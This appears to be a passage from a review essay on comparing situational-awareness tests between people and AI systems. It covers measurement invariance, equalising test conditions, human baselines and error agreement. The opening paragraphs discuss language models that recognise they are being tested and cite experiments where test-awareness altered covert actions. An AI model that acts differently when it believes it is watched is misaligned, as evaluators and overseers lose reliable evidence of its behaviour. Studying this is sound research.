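A change in behaviour would be informative for both drivers and models, but the absence of one means less for a model. Drivers always have a reason to avoid other cars, whereas a model that recognises a test may have no reason to act differently, and would then look the same as one that had noticed nothing. Donnelly and colleagues describe work by Li and colleagues (2026) that separates how recognisable a test is from how inclined a model is to act on recognising it, much as Endsley separates awareness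 from action. They also cite conflicting results about how much thoughts of being tested affect behaviour. Inserting or removing such thoughts changed how often models took covert actions in some experiments, but barely affected their answers in others.

The driver and the model probably also stay silent for different reasons. The driver cannot put the car's position into words, however the experimenter phrases the query. A model may be able to state its suspicion but not do so, because its training discouraged such remarks or because the task gave it no occasion to make them. In that case, asking the model should work better than waiting for it to volunteer the suspicion, and AISI's figures for Opus 4.6 are consistent with this.

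But asking a model whether it is being tested can prompt it to consider the possibility, just as a question can prompt awareness in human operators. With a model, the researcher can at least save the conversation, put the question to one copy and let another continue without it. If the first copy answers that this is a test, it could recognise one when prompted, but the researcher still does not know whether the second copy had thought of it.

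## What must be held equal for scores to be compared

When psychologists compare scores from different groups of people, they have to check that the test measures the same thing in each group, a condition called measurement invariance. For example, a researcher who translates a questionnaire has to check that its questions still measure the same thing for speakers of the other language. The condition applies equally when comparing an air traffic controller with a traffic program.

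### Measurement invariance

A test of situational awareness (SA) is invariant between people and machines if

P(score | attribute, group) = P(score | attribute)

The left side is the chance that a test taker gets a particular score, given its level of SA and whether it is a person or a machine. The right side is the same chance given SA alone. If the two sides are equal, then once you know a test taker's SA, knowing whether it is a person or a machine doesn't help you predict its score.

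*Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) argues against giving human tests to AI and takes this definition from a 1993 article by Meredith. The definition allows people and machines to score differently, since a machine with more SA should score higher.

In a hypothetical example, a person and a machine monitor the same traffic and answer ten recall queries about the present and ten projection queries about the future. The experimenter covers the person's display, as in SAGAT, then repeats the test with the display visible. The machine answers from its log both times.

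| Test taker | Recall queries correct | Projection queries correct | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machine | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Person, display covered | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Person, display in view | 10 | 8 | 18 |

The person and the machine tie when the display is covered, but the person leads by four points when it is in view, although neither understands the traffic any better. That lead assumes the person answers all ten recall queries correctly, which is generous, judging by the water plant experiment. Weighting the queries differently also changes the result. With the display covered, the person wins by 22 points to 18 if each projection query counts twice, and the machine wins by 24 to 20 if each recall query does.

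The difference between the two profiles with the display covered is probably not due to chance. If the test were invariant and all queries of one kind were equally hard, two test takers with 14 points each and these combined numbers of right answers would differ this much only about one time in 40. So either the test works differently for the two, or recall and projection are separate attributes that should not be combined in one total.

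Sühr and colleagues give a simple model of the answer to a single question:

*X* = α + λξ + ε

Here ξ is the amount of the attribute, and λ, the "loading", is how strongly the attribute affects the answer. The term α makes the question easier or harder for everyone in a group, and ε is random error. Covering the display lowers α for the person's recall queries but not for the machine's. If nothing else differed, a given rise in SA would add the same number of points to both scores, but we couldn't compare the person's and the machine's levels of SA.

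But λ probably differs as well. When a program answers recall queries by reading a complete log, its answers are weak evidence about the rest of its SA. For people, covering the display makes the queries test working memory as well as SA. Gonzalez and colleagues report that working memory mattered more for perception queries than for projection queries.

To test for invariance, researchers estimate these numbers separately in each group and compare them. Sühr and colleagues did this with a personality questionnaire. One of its statements, about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things, is meant to measure open-mindedness. Among 470 people its loading was 0.60, so open-mindedness accounted for about 36% (0.60²) of the variation in their answers. They then gave GPT-4 the questionnaire 100 times and found a loading of 0.25, or about 6% of the variation. They had to leave out 18 of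 the 60 statements because GPT-4 answered them the same way every time.

This result is not conclusive, because the 470 people had different personalities, whereas the 100 sets of answers came from one model that chooses its words partly at random. One person who filled in the questionnaire 100 times might produce low loadings too. A better test would use many different models, but Sühr and colleagues point out that nobody has settled what counts as a representative sample of models.

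### What a study can equalise

If a controller hears pilots on the radio and a program does not, an experimenter can give them the same information by supplying the program with transcripts or by taking away the controller's radio. Supplying transcripts shows what each can do with everything available, while taking away the radio shows how well the controller would do with only the program's data.

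Firestone, in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), recommends sometimes placing the same limits on people as on machines. In one example, an image-recognition program that had to pick from a fixed list of labels made a seemingly bizarre error, confidently labelling a meaningless pattern of bars and swirls "crossword puzzle". When people also had to choose from labels such as "crossword puzzle", "bagel" and "starfish", they agreed with the program more often than chance would predict.

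Differences in instructions and practice are also easy to overlook. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a study by Lakretz and colleagues in which people beat language models at matching subjects and verbs across nested clauses. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, but the models had been given only the test. When Lampinen then gave models a prompt with a few examples, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. In the AISA experiment, by contrast, the people had too little practice, because the controllers were using an unfamiliar simulator.

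Time is harder to equalise. Millière and Rathkopf cite evidence that a model may fail a problem when limited to a short chain of reasoning but solve it when allowed a longer one. They conclude that failing under a tight limit is poor evidence that the model lacks the ability. That is reasonable for a mathematics problem, but an air traffic forecast is useless if it arrives after the aircraft have passed each other. A fair SA test should give both sides the same deadline in the simulated traffic and let each use the time as it can.

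The same event has to count as a success for both the human and the software, and a false alarm has to carry the same penalty for both. The scoring rule should be the simplest condition to equalise, but the AISA study counted different things as lapses for the controllers and the software.

### What may stay unequal

Researchers who compare animal species face a similar problem. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* lists three preconditions for a valid comparison: every animal must be able to perceive the test, have the motor skills to respond to it and be motivated to take part. The first two are easiest to meet with closely related species, such as two kinds of primate. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* reviews many complex tasks and traces species differences on several of them to details of the test, such as the number of training examples.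 A controller and a program differ more than a bird and a monkey do, so there are more such details to check.

Memory is the clearest case. In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) tried to remove its influence from a test of learning from a single example. They showed 134 people five examples of each of five classes of computer-generated object, plus one example of a new class, then asked them to classify further objects. The objects were meaningless shapes with letters for names, so that past experience and language would not help. Blurred reminders of each class stayed on the screen so that nobody had to remember them. The program in the comparison was an image-recognition network.

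| Objects to classify | People | Program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar class, easy | 94.6% | 92.7% |
| New class, easy | 95.8% | 54.4% |
| Familiar class, hard | 71.9% | 79.6% |
| New class, hard | 70.4% | 36.7% |

The program beat people on hard objects from familiar classes and did far worse on every new class. As in the invented example, the winner depends on the mix of questions, and a single average would hide this. The reminders may also have changed the task because, as Cowley and colleagues acknowledge, people could have matched each object directly to the blurred pictures. Leaving a controller's display on has the same drawback.

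People and machines also have different sensors. Firestone describes an experiment by Elsayed and colleagues with images altered to make image-recognition programs mislabel them. People usually cannot see such alterations. The researchers placed a model of the human retina in front of the programs, so an alteration had to work even after the image passed through a humanlike eye. A picture of a cat altered this way so that the programs labeled it a dog also looked like a dog to people who saw it briefly. Part of the original difference therefore came from the eye rather than from how people and programs process the image. In SA, however, deciding where to look is part of a controller's skill, so differences that come from the eye are not all nuisances to remove.

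Goals are hard to make equal, even when the instructions state them. A controller whose goal is to keep aircraft apart may rightly ignore one that is well clear of the others. If the experimenter asks for that aircraft's altitude, the controller loses a point for using attention sensibly, while a program that stores everything gains one. Asking only about important aircraft would be fairer, but someone has to decide which aircraft are important, and a program that can watch them all at once doesn't need to make that choice.

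### Should machines take human tests?

Firestone, like Millière and Rathkopf, wants researchers to make these comparisons more carefully. Sühr and colleagues want them to stop giving human tests to AI and to develop tests specifically for it.

Firestone's case depends on distinguishing what a system knows (its competence) from what it does when tested (its performance). Babies let go of their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. But in experiments they look longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface, which suggests they expect objects to fall. Similarly, a machine may know more than a test designed for people reveals.

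Besides giving people a machine's limits or machines a person's limits, Firestone suggests giving each a different version of the task. In one study, people could recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph, but their accuracy dropped sharply once the patch shrank past a critical size, while the programs' accuracy declined gradually. The researchers had chosen the patches to suit people. When others chose patches to suit the programs, the programs' accuracy also dropped sharply.

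Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers are quick to discount a machine's success but tend to accept its failure as proof that it lacks an ability. They call the second mistake "auxiliary oversight", because it ignores obstacles unrelated to the ability. They also criticise "mechanistic chauvinism", which is dismissing a machine's success because its method is not the human one. On their view, a program can add if it has learned a general method of addition, even one that no person uses, but not if it only looks up memorised sums.

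To prevent an enthusiast from calling every failure an obstacle, Millière and Rathkopf require that an obstacle actually lower performance and be conceptually independent of the ability under test. Covering the display clearly lowers people's scores, but it is less clear whether the covered display is independent of SA. Two controllers could give the same wrong answer about an aircraft for different reasons. One has forgotten the aircraft and would not have looked at it again, and so has lost awareness of it. The other was about to check the screen and has arguably lost only the means of answering.

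The distinction between competence and performance also applies better to lasting abilities than to passing states. A baby who fails one test of understanding gravity can take a better one next week. But if a controller misses a query at 10:04, a fairer test at 10:30 can't show what the controller knew at 10:04.

Sühr and colleagues compare a language model taking a personality test to a robot arm wearing a heart rate monitor. The monitor may display a number even though the robot has no pulse. They also object that many comparisons are almost certain to find a similarity. On a questionnaire scored from 1 to 5, people's averages are often near the middle. Because some statements are scored in reverse, a model that gives every statement the same answer can also average near the middle, even if it has no personality. The tie at 14 in the invented example is equally weak evidence that the person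 and the machine have the same amount of SA.

The analogy with the pulse fits SA less well than it fits personality. An experimenter can check an answer about an aircraft's altitude against the true altitude, but has nothing to check a response to "I am inventive" against. Reporting that a machine got ten altitudes right doesn't require measurement invariance, but concluding that the machine and a person are equally aware does. Sühr and colleagues accept that comparing performance on human tests can be informative, so the two sides disagree less than the paper's title suggests.

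Millière and Rathkopf's best reply is that human abilities are only a starting point. Researchers look for something like a human ability in a model, find out how the model does the task, and revise the concept accordingly. Sühr and colleagues could answer that the revised concept needs a new test, which is what they recommend.

Fair comparisons do not always favour machines, which is the strongest reason to continue making them. Firestone discusses image-recognition networks that had to judge whether two shapes were the same or different. People needed six examples for one such problem, while the best network was not reliably above chance after a million. None of Firestone's three adjustments could plausibly explain the gap. This comparison could have gone either way, and Sühr and colleagues want a good test to carry that kind of risk.

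Even this difference applies only to particular designs. The networks passed signals in one direction, without feedback. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) find that networks may not need feedback for visual reasoning tasks, contrary to earlier suggestions.

Tests made only for AI would avoid most of these problems and would suit a developer comparing two programs. But choosing between a program and a human controller requires some comparison with people, even if only of results.

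### Sound human reference scores

Such a comparison depends on an accurate human score. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* criticises "anthropofabulation", the habit of judging machines against an inflated idea of human ability. The real controllers had more lapses than the AISA system on the same conflicts, though the conflicts the system missed would look bad beside an imaginary controller who missed none.

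The human score can also be too low, or come from too few people. Cowley and colleagues cite a claim that a program had exceeded human performance at classifying images, but the human score came from one person. They recommend reporting how many people took the test, how the researchers recruited them, how much experience they had and how much their scores varied. Researchers should also try the test on a few people first and check that participants are paying attention.

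Cowley and colleagues would exclude members of the research team from the human reference group because they have their own ideas about how to do the task. By that standard, the trained researcher who flew the simulated drone in the Arizona experiments can't serve as a human reference, but can still be an example of what good teamwork can achieve. They also advise researchers to decide whether novices or experts are the right comparison, but the wargame benchmark's human score mixes the two.

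Developers of language models have begun to receive similar advice. *STREAM (ChemBio) (2025)*, a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, recommends reporting the number, qualifications and recruitment of the people in any human baseline, the resources they could use, and how their test differed from the AI's. A developer with no human baseline should explain why one would not be appropriate or feasible. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations? (2025)* compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard. All three included several of the recommended details, but many details appeared inconsistently and some were missing from all three. The advice on human baselines is not specific to chemistry, so developers of an SA benchmark could follow it unchanged.

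The answer key needs checking too. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, gave 117 people questions from nine AI benchmarks, mostly about social and moral judgement. On average, people's answers matched the official ones only 69.7% of the time. On one benchmark, about whether a remark was supportive, the figure was 45%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Participants rated each option on a sliding scale instead of choosing one, which may have caused some of the disagreement. For a query about altitude, the simulator's record is a better key than popular opinion. But experienced controllers may be split on a query such as "which conflict is most urgent?", and a machine should not lose points for giving an answer that half of them would give.

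### Comparisons without a common scale

Some useful comparisons do not require an SA score. The simplest compares success on a stated task, the kind of measure that Dekker and Hollnagel would prefer. An air traffic provider might require a warning at least two minutes before 95% of conflicts, with no more than one false alarm an hour, and test both a controller and a program against that requirement. The result applies only to traffic like that in the trial, and Sühr and colleagues warn that a comparison between people and a model on one task may not hold on another.

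A second approach is to compare errors. Ying and colleagues distinguish human-level systems, which match people's accuracy, from human-like ones, which also show similar patterns of error and uncertainty. Returning to the invented example with the display covered, the person missed four recall queries that the machine got right, and two projection queries. Even if the machine missed those same two, the pair would both be right or both be wrong on only 12 of the 20 queries. Two test takers who each get 70% right, and whose errors are unrelated, would agree on 11.6 on average (0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58). A standard measure of agreement beyond chance, Cohen's kappa, is then

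κ = (0.60 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.05

A kappa of 1 would mean that they missed exactly the same queries, and 0 would mean that their misses overlapped no more than expected by chance. The machine here has a human-level total, but its pattern of misses is not human-like. To interpret the figure, an experimenter would also need the kappa for two people, who might not agree very closely either. High agreement between a person and the machine would not prove that they think alike, since some queries may be hard for everyone but for different reasons. A low kappa is better if the program is meant to catch what the controller misses.

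A third approach is to change the situation and see whose performance suffers. The experimenter might add traffic, remove one aircraft's altitude reports or cover the display. This compares each test taker with itself, so nobody has to assume that 80% means the same for the human and the program. The sizes of the drops are still hard to compare, because a fall from 95% to 85% need not represent the same loss of SA as a fall from 60% to 50%. It is safer to compare which changes hurt each of them most. A controller might suffer most from extra traffic and cope with missing altitude reports by asking the pilot, while a program with no radio might cope with the traffic and suffer most from the missing reports.

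The same change can hurt a program and a controller for different reasons. With 10 aircraft there are 45 pairs that could conflict, and with 30 there are 435. A program that checks every pair may run out of computing time. A controller doesn't check every pair, but may stop looking at part of the screen. The experimenter could test the explanation for the program by replaying the same traffic on a faster computer. The controller would remember some of that traffic the second time, so testing the explanation for the controller would take new scenarios of similar difficulty, or more controllers.
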